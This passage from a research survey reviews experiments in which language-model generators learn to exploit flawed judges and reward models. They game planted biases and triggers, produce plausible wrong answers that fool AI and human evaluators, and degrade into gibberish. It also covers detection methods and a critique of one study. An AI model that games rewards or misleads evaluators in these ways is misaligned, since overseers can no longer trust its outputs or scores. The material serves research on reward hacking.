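The team collected 53,447 incorrect credits and sorted them by cause with help from GPT-5.4. In 36%, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In another 35%, the judge credited a point that the answer had only implied or left unsupported. In the rest, the judge accepted something related but less specific than the criterion required. These answers are much closer to convincing wrong answers than an invented refusal is, because the generator attempted the question and a quick reader could easily repeat the judge's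 mistakes.

The mix of causes hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors. The generator seems to have learned to produce more of the kinds of answers that judges already misread, rather than new kinds.

A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. After the medical run with the strong judge, the three panel models compared answers from the trained and untrained generators. They preferred the trained generator's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained generator's on 78.4% when they did not. On 7-point scales, they rated the trained generator's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

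The rubrics' weighting is a likely reason. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of satisfied criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. Answers became longer and made more claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that these are only correlations, and they trained each configuration once.

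It isn't clear which of the two verdicts to trust. The judges without a rubric may dislike long answers, while a patient might welcome a more complete one. The drop in factual correctness is harder to explain away, but language models judged that too. Still, in both fields, overall quality fell less than half as much with the strong judge as with the weak one.

### How long a generator takes to find a planted bias

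Ordinary judges have many biases, so it is hard to tell which of them a generator is exploiting or when it started. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a testbed with a known bias that they added themselves. One judge gives an ordinary rubric score. Another checks whether the answer has a specific feature, which earns the generator a bonus of 0.5. The team trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and healthcare questions, with Qwen3.5-27B as both judges.

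The team considers exploitation to have begun once the total reward has diverged from the ordinary score and many of the top-scoring answers contain the feature. The table gives the training step at which this happened.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | No exploitation | 68 |
| Specific words | 116 | 91 |
| A specific layout | 301 | No exploitation |
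| Praise of the answer itself | 478 | 460 |

The exact step depends on the thresholds. For most runs, changing them shifts it by fewer than 50 steps, but for the layout bonus the start could be anywhere between steps 301 and 443.

The timing of exploitation matched how often the feature occurred in good answers early in training. The team compared the odds of finding the feature in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. For self-praise, the odds in good answers were only a little over half those in poor ones, and exploitation took the longest to begin. For blessing phrases and specific words, the odds were about equal, and exploitation began early. A plausible reason is that training reinforces everything in a successful answer, including features that had nothing to do with its success. But this pattern rests on six runs. The team suspects that exploitation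 did not occur in two runs because the generator hardly ever happened to produce the feature.

Once exploitation began, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in every run except the one with the layout bonus. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced that layout only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A larger bonus made the generator find a bias sooner but did not make the layout spread faster. The layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers at every bonus size the team tried.

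Because of these delays, a short training run can miss biases in a judge. A developer who stopped after 400 steps would have seen no exploitation of the bias towards self-praise, which turned out to be the most harmful one. The healthcare generator that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for the start of exploitation in the training logs. They gave it the tasks, the answers and the total score, but not the bonus or the ordinary score separately. The best version compared early and late answers, and its estimate of the start was within 20 steps of the reference on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases. However, the planted features are fairly easy to spot by comparing answers over time, and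 a subtle reasoning error might not leave such a clear trace.

### When the gold judge shares the weakness

If the proxy and gold scores rise together, the generator may have improved, or it may have found a weakness that both judges share. Two studies that used gpt-oss-120b show how much depends on the setup. Mahmoud and colleagues used it as the strong training judge, and three newer models largely confirmed its verdicts. Liu and colleagues used it as the gold standard, and a generator with 8 billion parameters learned to fool it almost completely. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and the form of grading differed. But a judge that shows high agreement on one generator's answers may still fail against another generator or in a longer run. If Liu and colleagues had stopped at step 600, they would have had little warning of the jump that followed.

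The 2022 curves have a similar limitation. Gao and colleagues used a gold judge with the same architecture as the reward models trained on its labels, and they warn that correlations between reward models could make the synthetic results differ from real ones. Their setup also leaves out any mismatch between the gold judge's labels and what people want. If optimization exploits that mismatch too, a developer who relies on the gold score will stop optimizing too late.

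Using a gold judge from another developer, or asking the same judge a different question, can uncover some shared errors. In the medical run, removing the rubric alone reversed the panel's preference. But neither step guarantees independence, and a disagreement doesn't show which judge is right.

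## Training experiments scored against known answers

Researchers can check the final answer to an arithmetic problem against a key, so they don't have to decide which judge to trust. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI used such problems to study best-of-n selection. They collected 8,500 grade-school word problems, now known as GSM8K, and set aside 1,000 for testing. A GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. A second model of the same size, the *verifier*, learned to predict which solutions ended in the right number. On the test problems, the team kept the solution that the verifier scored highest.

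With 100 solutions to choose from, the two small models together slightly outperformed a fine-tuned GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters that answered each question once. Accuracy kept rising up to 400 solutions per problem and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that larger samples contained more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They are almost certainly right, since drawing more solutions can only raise the chance that at least one is correct.

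With some recent judges, accuracy starts to fall after far fewer samples. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), selecting answers with the reward model EurusPRM-Stage2 gave 66.0% accuracy on GSM8K with 32 samples per problem, 62.1% with 64 and 57.5% with 128. With Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode as the judge, accuracy stayed between 91% and 93%.

An answer key can contain mistakes, but the wording of an answer can't change the key. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of their problems have serious errors. If the key is wrong on 2% of the questions, measured accuracy is off by at most 2 percentage points at any stage of training. The error from scoring with a stronger judge has no such limit, because the generator can drift towards the answers that judge gets wrong. The key must stay hidden from both the generator and the training judge, and scoring against it doesn't detect faulty reasoning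 behind a right number.

### A model that trained on its own verdicts

Zhou used GSM8K to study what a generator learns from a judge that has no answer key. Qwen3-4B served as both generator and judge. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and graded them. When it accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, the two became a training pair for DPO. To keep the generator's accuracy low, Zhou made it answer in a short fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off.

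The table shows results on the 1,319 questions in the published test set. The first two rows are averages over three runs, and the last two come from one of those runs.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that match the key | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| False-positive rate | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Discrimination | 31 points | 6 points |

This judge was poor from the start. Before training, about 28% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 21% of answers picked at random. After training, an answer it accepted was only about one percentage point more likely to be correct than one picked at random.

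The pairs help explain why the generator didn't learn arithmetic. If the judge makes the same errors on training questions and the four answers to a question are independent, about 70% of the pairs consist of two wrong answers, one accepted and one rejected. Such a pair can only teach the generator which wrong answers the judge accepts. In about 27% of the pairs, the accepted answer is correct and the rejected one is wrong. The remaining few have a wrong answer accepted and a correct one rejected, or contain two correct answers.

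Zhou also ran a control in which the answer key, not the judge, decided which answer in each pair was better, using the same questions and algorithm. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge–truth gap barely changed. In the matching run that used the judge's verdicts, the acceptance rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. So the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, not DPO alone. However, the 3-point gain is small, which suggests that such a short training run could not have taught the generator much arithmetic under any reward.

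After training, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were tidy solutions with arithmetic mistakes that a person could find only by checking the sums. They were shorter on average than the wrong answers it had accepted before training, so the generator had not simply learned to pad its answers.

### Other judges accepted the same errors

A generator that trains on its own verdicts might learn quirks that only its own judge has. To test this, Zhou gave the answers from before and after training to models that had taken no part in it.

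| Judge | False-positive rate before | False-positive rate after | Loss of discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% | 25 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 26 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 21 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 16 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 19 points |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 44% | 55% | 23 points |

The errors clearly transferred to Gemma, which comes from a different company. The evidence from Llama is weaker, because its false-positive rate rose by only 9 points and more than half of its lost discrimination came from accepting fewer correct answers (65%, down from 75%). The table shows the mildest of the three runs. Across all three, the three-judge panel's false-positive rate rose to an average of 65%.

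Using the panel as the training judge didn't help. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, rose from 56% to 85%. Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If so, an answer that looks plausible enough will pass every judge on the panel, and adding more judges of the same kind only means that answers have to look a little more plausible.

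### Code, and a second model family

Zhou's best-of-16 experiment on programming problems produced a 59-point gap without any training. It is more realistic than the GSM8K runs in one way, because the generator could reason at length and nothing kept its accuracy artificially low.

Zhou then had other models judge the same 1,920 programs. Gemma-3-12B's gap after selection was 52 points, close to the original judge's. Llama-3.1-8B's gap depended almost entirely on its prompt. With a strict prompt, it rejected so many programs that the gap was −11 points, and with a lenient prompt the gap was +72 points.

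Zhou also ran the GSM8K loop with Gemma-3-12B in both roles, using five random seeds. In three runs, the acceptance rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, the acceptance rate did not rise, ending at 60% and 64%. When Qwen3-4B judged the answers from three of the five runs, its false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% and 64% in the two where the acceptance rate had risen, and fell slightly in the one where it had not.

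A sample of five is too small to say how often the problem occurs. With three out of five affected, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 15% to 95%. But the split shows that one clean training run is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

Answers also got longer in the affected Gemma runs, whereas they got shorter in the Qwen runs. The share of Gemma answers cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44% in the affected runs. In the unaffected runs, it was 12% and 23%. A solution that stops partway through isn't very convincing, so part of the inflation in the affected runs may come from a cruder weakness in the judge than a susceptibility to convincing errors.

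### A judge that answers first

Zhou eliminated nearly all of the wrong acceptances by changing the judging procedure. After training, the ordinary judge accepted 89% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 questions. A prompt telling it to solve the problem itself and reject when in doubt lowered this only to 71.9%. Zhou then made the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's, and accept only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer in this sample, even though the judge could see the generator's solution throughout.

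Withholding the generator's answer until the judge had finished worked about as well. On the full test set, that version accepted 97% of the correct answers and about 1% of the wrong ones.

The method works because of a simple limit. Let $A$ be the generator's wrong answer, $S$ the judge's own answer, and $s$ the judge's accuracy on the questions that the generator got wrong. The judge can accept $A$ only if $S=A$, and in that case $S$ is wrong too. Hence

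$$\mathrm{FPR}=\Pr[S=A]\;\le\;\Pr[S\text{ is wrong}]=1-s$$

Qwen3-4B solves 93% of these problems when it works through them, so an independent judge would accept at most 7% of wrong answers. The actual rate is lower because two wrong answers rarely match. As long as the judge answers independently, nothing the generator writes can lower $s$. The judge that Zhou only told to solve the problem accepted ten times as many wrong answers as this ceiling allows, so it can't have been solving the problems independently of the answers it was shown.

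A judge that solves only 20% of the problems has a ceiling of 80%, which gives little protection. Its wrong answers will also match the generator's more often if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. On the programming problems, where the judge compared approaches or programs instead of single numbers, answering first reduced Qwen3-8B's gap after selection from 38 to 23 points. The gap for the weaker Qwen3-1.7B grew from 59 to 64 points. Qwen3-14B's gap was 23 points, the same as Qwen3-8B's.

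The GSM8K experiment strongly favours the judge. The same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge but about 20% as a generator, only because Zhou had switched off the generator's reasoning. In practice, a developer would let the generator reason too, and the questions it still got wrong would tend to be ones that an equally capable judge would also get wrong.

The answering judge in the Gemma experiments also had its reasoning mode switched on and could write up to 2,048 tokens, whereas the ordinary judge could write at most 256. Some of the improvement may come from these differences rather than from the order of the steps.

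When used as a training reward, the method prevented inflation. In three runs with Qwen3-4B, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. But the generator's accuracy hardly changed, so the reward had no visible benefit beyond preventing inflation. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out most essays and advice.

All of these results come from a single-author preprint whose largest model has 14 billion parameters. The effect was also small where the generator was usually right, as expected from the gap identity. On the harder problems in the MATH dataset, where accuracy was 64%, the gap was 9 points before training. Even so, in a run on school mathematics with reasoning switched on, the judge accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers.

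### Weaknesses that the generator can and can't reach

Zhou's judge had the weaknesses Qwen3 already had. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted weaknesses deliberately so they could tell exactly when a generator was exploiting one. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756.

The harm came more from the habits that accompany a chosen word than from the word itself. With "python", the Qwen model ended at 0.6% accuracy, while a separate run with a correct checker ended at 85.6%. The model could have done the sum properly and added the word at the end, but it learned to write a short program and make up its output. With "Certainly", it mostly put the word in front of an ordinary solution, and accuracy stalled at 64.3%.

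Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a trigger $t$. They take the set $S_t$ of early answers that contain the trigger and average how much better or worse these answers are than others to the same question:

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^*(y)$$

Here $A^*(y)$ is the answer's reward from a correct checker, relative to the group average and divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive value means that answers with the trigger tend to be right. The team then trained about 60 more generators, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the pattern:

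| Phrase that earned the reward | Share of early answers with the phrase | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

The generator rewarded for "reason step by" eventually repeated its instructions and never gave an answer. "Let me verify" had an equally bad conditional advantage but was less common, and it disappeared from the answers before it did any damage. The two phrases associated with correct work became more common as correct work did. After that, nearly every answer earned the reward, so the reward no longer pushed the generator to improve.

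A generator that never produces the trigger can't exploit it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training and learned as well as it did with a correct checker. The same checker ruined another generator, so a finding about a judge's safety applies only to the generators it was tested with.

A checker's initial false-positive rate was a poor predictor of how much it hurt training. The Qwen model reached 85.6% with a correct checker and still reached 82.2% with one that accepted a random half of all wrong answers. With a checker that accepted any number within 10% of the correct result, the model reached only 69.2%, and the checker's false-positive rate approached 100% within about 50 steps. When the team narrowed the accepted range to only one side of the correct result, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the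 generators did worse, presumably because they had learned to aim too high or too low.

Near misses are the closest thing in this study to convincing wrong answers, because someone who checks only the rough size of a result would accept them. When near misses were rewarded, the two base models' accuracy plateaued rather than collapsed, since getting close to the right answer takes most of the same work as getting it right. The instruction-tuned model's accuracy, however, fell at every tolerance except 0.01%, because it could already get close at the start and earned no extra reward for being exact.

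Occasionally using a correct checker helped in some cases. With one on every tenth step, the runs that would have stalled mostly recovered. Preventing the "python" collapse required one on every second step. In most cases the generator still produced the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work.

Experiments that plant triggers in a single type of sum are far from ordinary training, and naturally occurring flaws can be harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi report that incomplete program tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out tests by only 0.2. On inspection, only about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed stricter ones were actually wrong, so even an answer key made of program tests needs some checking.

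### Rule-based, generative and discriminative judges

When a judge has the correct answer, it only needs to decide whether the generator's answer means the same thing. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of judge for this task in mathematics. A *rule-based* judge applies fixed rules for when two expressions are equal. A *generative* judge is a language model that writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. A *discriminative* judge is a model that gives the verdict directly.

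Rule-based judges almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected 14% of the correct ones on average, for example because of an unexpected unit or format. They rejected more correct answers when the generator was stronger. Huang and colleagues therefore built a hybrid, in which a language model rechecks every answer the rules reject. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with several versions of this hybrid and tested the best checkpoint of each run on six mathematics benchmarks.

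With rules alone, the generator's average score was 55.0. Adding an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model as a second judge raised it to 57.3. The team then fine-tuned that model to judge better. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, the share of correct answers it recognized rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%. But the generator trained with the fine-tuned judge reached only 55.6. After about 450 training steps, the generator's reward rose sharply while its scores from GPT-4o, which also had the correct answers, kept falling. By then, the generator was writing single symbols, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish.

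The reward from the discriminative judge, xVerify-3B, stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's throughout training, and the generator kept improving. Huang and colleagues suggest that a judge that writes out its reasoning gives the generator more text to interfere with. This is plausible, but the judges also differed in size and training data, and only one discriminative judge went through a training run. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on open-ended tasks, judges that gave a score without reasoning failed first. The discriminative judge's advantage may therefore hold only when it has a correct answer to compare with.

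The ordinary small model was almost as easy to fool as the fine-tuned one. It accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned version and 0.2% for xVerify. Yet no generator exploited this flaw during training. Huang and colleagues think their generator was too weak to find it, which would fit Egashira and colleagues' result that a trigger does no harm until the generator produces it. If Huang and colleagues are right, the same judge could fail with a stronger generator.

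### Rewarding individual steps

Generators have also exploited *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution and so should make it harder to earn a reward with a bad argument. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) used two of these models as the training reward. With Skywork-1.5B, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy stayed near zero. With Qwen-7B, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within the first 100 training steps, and accuracy dropped to zero.

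Training raised the generator's average reward from 0.246 to 0.641. To measure how much of that gain depended on style, the researchers rephrased the trained generator's answers without changing the reasoning. The reward fell to 0.472, so 43% of the gain came from wording. The study attributes the rest to content, but the near-zero accuracy suggests that the higher-scoring content mostly wasn't more correct.

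Agrawal, Liu and Huang saw a similar result when they used a process reward model to score whole answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, reward and accuracy diverged, and training then collapsed for a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, whose accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 71.1% to 31.2%. The team avoided the problem by using the process reward model only for questions on which every sampled answer was wrong. The answer key then always determined the reward for a correct answer, and the process reward model's scores could only influence which wrong answers the generator moved away from.

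*ScalePRM* (2025) reports successful training with a process reward model that writes out its reasoning about each step. This model trained better generators than versions that gave only a verdict. The study also tested rewarding answers that matched the majority of 16 attempts. That reward worked about as well as a real answer key at first, but collapsed after 150 steps, when the generator had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

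### Which runs ended in convincing errors

A fall in accuracy doesn't show whether the generator is writing gibberish or subtle mistakes, so the table sorts the runs by what the wrong answers looked like.

| Run | Did the judge have the correct answer? | Wrong answers that earned the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Qwen3-4B | No | Tidy solutions with errors in the arithmetic |
| Zhou, affected Gemma-3-12B runs | No | Longer solutions, many of them possibly cut off |
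| Egashira and colleagues, near-miss checker | Yes | Numbers close to the correct result |
| Egashira and colleagues, "python" | Yes | Programs with made-up output |
| Egashira and colleagues, "reason step by" | Yes | The instructions, repeated |
| Huang and colleagues, fine-tuned generative judge | Yes | Single symbols and gibberish |
| *Reward Under Attack*, Qwen-7B | No | Nearly the same output every time |

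Only the Qwen runs and the near-miss checker clearly produced convincing errors, and the researchers had designed the near-miss checker to tolerate such errors. The made-up program output might fool a reader, but the checker rewarded it only for containing a word. Gupta and Joshi give the accuracy for the collapse that Agrawal and colleagues saw but do not describe the answers.

The pattern probably depends partly on whether the judge has the correct answer. When it does, an ordinary wrong answer fails a direct comparison, so the generator gains most from text that disrupts the comparison, such as a lone symbol or the empty headings in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run. A judge without the correct answer can be fooled by a plausible mistake, so a generator that already makes many such mistakes can score well without stranger outputs.

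The amount of training may matter just as much. Each of Zhou's main runs made at most 192 updates to the generator, so it stayed fairly close to where it started and still wrote readable solutions. Most of the runs that ended in gibberish or repetition used reinforcement learning, often for several hundred steps. *Reward Under Attack* shows that training against a judge that isn't given the correct answer can also lead a generator to produce degenerate output, within 100 steps. Convincing errors could therefore be an early stage in some runs, before the output becomes obviously bad. If so, a developer who stops training early because the outputs still look sensible would stop when the errors are hardest to see.

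## Experiments with human judges

Anyone would reject many of the outputs that earn a high score from a flawed reward model, such as a lone opening brace. To find out whether optimization also produces errors that people accept, researchers have to show people answers from before and after training and know which answers are correct.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of optimizing against a judge, using 45 human evaluators and about 150 hours of judging. The evaluators accepted far more of the models' wrong answers after RLHF than before. A later re-examination found faults in the training that change what this result means.

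### Two tasks and three rewards

The question-answering task used QuALITY, a set of questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. A group of three to five people without a time limit had determined the correct answers. The team reduced the options for each question to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The generator chose an option and wrote an argument for it.

The programming task used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems. The problems have an average of 34 unit tests each, which run a program on a given input and check the output. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

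The team first trained two small generators to imitate examples, Llama-2-7B for answering questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for writing programs, and then trained them with PPO against one of three rewards. For questions, the *task-specific* reward model was trained on human verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected on arguments about QuALITY passages. The *general* reward model was trained on about 38,700 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena.

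Because there weren't enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, the team studied how its evaluators checked code. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as different evaluators' verdicts did with each other (0.63) and more strongly than actual correctness did (0.49).

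### Who judged the answers, and for what pay

The 35 evaluators who judged answers to questions came from the freelancing site Upwork. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The team had hired 45 and dropped those who did badly in a trial round, especially people who agreed with whatever the generator argued. The 10 evaluators who judged programs, chosen from 20, were mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering with experience in Python.

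Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question and could read the full passage. They had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. They didn't know whether an answer came from the generator before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice.

Judges earned \$3 for a correct verdict on a question and \$1.50 for an incorrect one. For programs, a correct verdict paid \$9 at full confidence and \$4 at 75% confidence. A wrong verdict paid \$1 at full confidence and \$2 at 75%, and "unsure" also paid \$2. A judge who thinks a verdict has probability $p$ of being right can therefore expect $1+8p$ dollars at full confidence and $2+2p$ at 75%. Full confidence pays more whenever $p$ is above one in six, which is always true of the verdict the judge thinks more likely. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn readers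 not to treat the stated confidence as a probability.

### Approval rose and accuracy didn't

The table shows how human verdicts changed between the starting generator and the trained one.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific reward model (questions) | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General reward model (questions) | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
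| Two easiest tests (programs) | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The generators' accuracy hardly changed, and with the general reward model it fell by 1.8 points. The false-positive rates cover only questions that the generator got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise.

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. If half of the answers are correct, as was roughly the case with the general reward model, discrimination equals one minus twice the error rate. On that assumption, discrimination would have fallen from about 18 points to 4 with the general reward model, and from 14 to −17 with the task-specific one. A negative value means that answers the evaluators approved were more likely to be wrong than those they rejected.

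Each false-positive rate was measured on about 100 wrong answers. The team sampled 200 questions on which the two generators were both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers, and another 50 on which they differed. With one verdict per answer, the 95% margin of error on each increase would be about 13 points, and all three increases are larger than that.

Error rates rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible ones don't explain the result. The share was 71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming. All three increases were statistically significant, though only barely in programming (p = 0.049, compared with 0.003 for the other two). Evaluators tried at least as hard with the trained generator. They used the full three minutes for questions from both generators, and they spent slightly longer on the trained generator's programs (558 seconds compared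 with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained generator's mistakes were harder to spot because its arguments were more coherent and its faulty programs often passed the evaluators' tests.

### A control with a correct reward

Wen and colleagues also trained generators with a reward given only for choosing the right option or writing a program that passed every test. People judged the results on 160 of the 250 questions. Accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards.

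On the question-answering task, evaluators often chose "unsure" because this reward didn't improve the generator's arguments. On programs, they became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better. PPO alone therefore doesn't explain why people became so much worse at judging. The imperfect rewards were the main cause, as the judge's verdicts were in Zhou's comparison with an answer key.

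### Unintended and intended sophistry

Wen and colleagues call the effect *unintended sophistry*. They contrast it with *intended sophistry*, in which researchers steer a model towards misleading people through the reward, the training examples or the prompt. Their examples include a model that Sharma and colleagues told to deceive its readers, and a "sleeper agent" that Hubinger and colleagues trained to write insecure code when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Denison and colleagues used rewards they had designed to be exploitable. Wen and colleagues claim that their own training used only ordinary rewards, data and prompts, so the misleading answers emerged without anyone asking for them.

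The distinction matters for detection. Earlier work had used a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognize a sleeper agent's faulty programs with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a random faulty output a higher suspicion score than a random sound one, so guessing would score 50%. The team built an improved version of this probe and tried many settings. It still worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the generator they had trained.

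They conclude that a detector's success on deliberately corrupted models is weak evidence of its success on naturally occurring errors. That seems right, but the probe may have failed for a simple reason. A sleeper agent responds to a trigger, which probably leaves a clear trace in its activations. A 7-billion-parameter model that can't solve a programming problem may have no internal sign that its solution is wrong, which would leave the probe nothing to detect. A generator that did have such a sign might be easier to catch.

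### Faults in the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, presented at ICLR 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the claim that the training was ordinary. They had meant to build on the original paper, which appeared at the same conference a year earlier, and began by rerunning its code with the general reward model. As in the original, reward rose and accuracy fell slightly.

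However, their trained generators chose the same letter for about 98% of the questions, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that the original team had published already chose B 88.5% of the time.

The code cut every passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues showed GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. In 86% to 88% of cases, it did not. A generator that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed on the others would be right about 56% of the time. The starting generator was already right about 52% of the time, so honest improvement could add only about four points.

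The reward models had even less information, because they never saw the passage. They received only the question, the two options and the generator's argument, so they could judge only whether the argument sounded right. The task-specific reward model had learned to imitate the verdicts of people who hadn't read the full passage either, but those people had other help, including a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine. The reward models had no such tool, so an invented quotation could earn as much reward in training as a real one.

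The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which affected about a third of them. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have pushed the generator towards dense code that people find hard to read.

### What happened after the repairs

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the question-answering setup with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the generator and the reward model, which required Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model that can read longer texts. They also had the generator reason before choosing an option and gave the reward model clearer instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. In the original experiment, accuracy had ended at about 50%.

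In a further run, they kept the new model and the reasoning step but went back to the shortened passages and a reward model that couldn't see them. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. This undercuts their statement that the missing text caused all of the reward hacking. The new model or the new prompt must have mattered too, and they didn't test which.

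Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow, because it requires accuracy to fall. A generator whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance wouldn't count, although it could be learning to write more persuasive arguments for its guesses. In the original study, accuracy fell by only 1.8 points, and the claim that the model misled people was based on the evaluators' false-positive rate.

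Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. They also did not retrain a generator against the task-specific reward model, although they see no reason why it would avoid the same problems. For programming, they inspected the code and data and measured the starting model's accuracy, but did not rerun the training. Limited computing power was part of the reason, since a single run with full passages used eight large GPUs for about three days.

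Nobody knows how people would judge the repaired generator's remaining mistakes. Higher accuracy doesn't settle this. Suppose the false-positive rate had risen from 47% to 70%, as in the original study, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Out of 100 answers, the number of wrong ones that people accept would fall from about 24 to 20. Users would be better off overall but worse at recognizing the remaining errors.

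### The original authors' reply

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original authors consider the limited information part of the design. They argue that real evaluators don't have time to check every claim against a long article, and that a reward model without the passage simulates this. They add that popular reinforcement-learning software commonly shortens long texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. In their view, a flawed reward doesn't make the resulting deception intentional. They never rewarded the generator for misleading people or trained it on examples of doing so, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

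People who rate answers for pay often do skim, so the argument about hurried evaluators has some merit. But the study's own evaluators had the passage for three minutes, so the reward model was a worse judge than the people it was supposed to represent. Hurried evaluators also aren't a reason to show the generator only a tenth of the passage. A developer who found this in a real training run would treat it as a bug, even if it came from the software's default settings. The paper describes its method as standard but doesn't mention either restriction.

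### How much of the claim survives

The re-examination doesn't dispute that the evaluators accepted many more wrong answers after training, and the control suggests that the reward was largely responsible. But the re-examination does change the conclusion these results support. The question-answering runs show that training for approval can make wrong answers more convincing to people when the generator usually can't find the right answer and the judge can't check it. The effect carried over from a reward model to people who had played no part in the training, even though they had more information than the reward model did.

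Those conditions are extreme here, but a milder form could occur in ordinary training on questions too hard for both the generator and the judge. Zhou's generator was in a similar position with its reasoning switched off, and it also gained approval without gaining accuracy. The runs don't show that ordinary RLHF misleads people on questions the generator could learn to answer. The one repaired run is evidence against that, at least for accuracy.

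The programming result has held up better. About two thirds of the problem descriptions were complete, and the reward approximated reasonably well how the evaluators checked programs. However, its statistics are the weakest, since it depends on ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049. A replication with complete prompts, a longer output limit and more programmers would be the most useful next experiment.

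### Errors that remain after training on correctness

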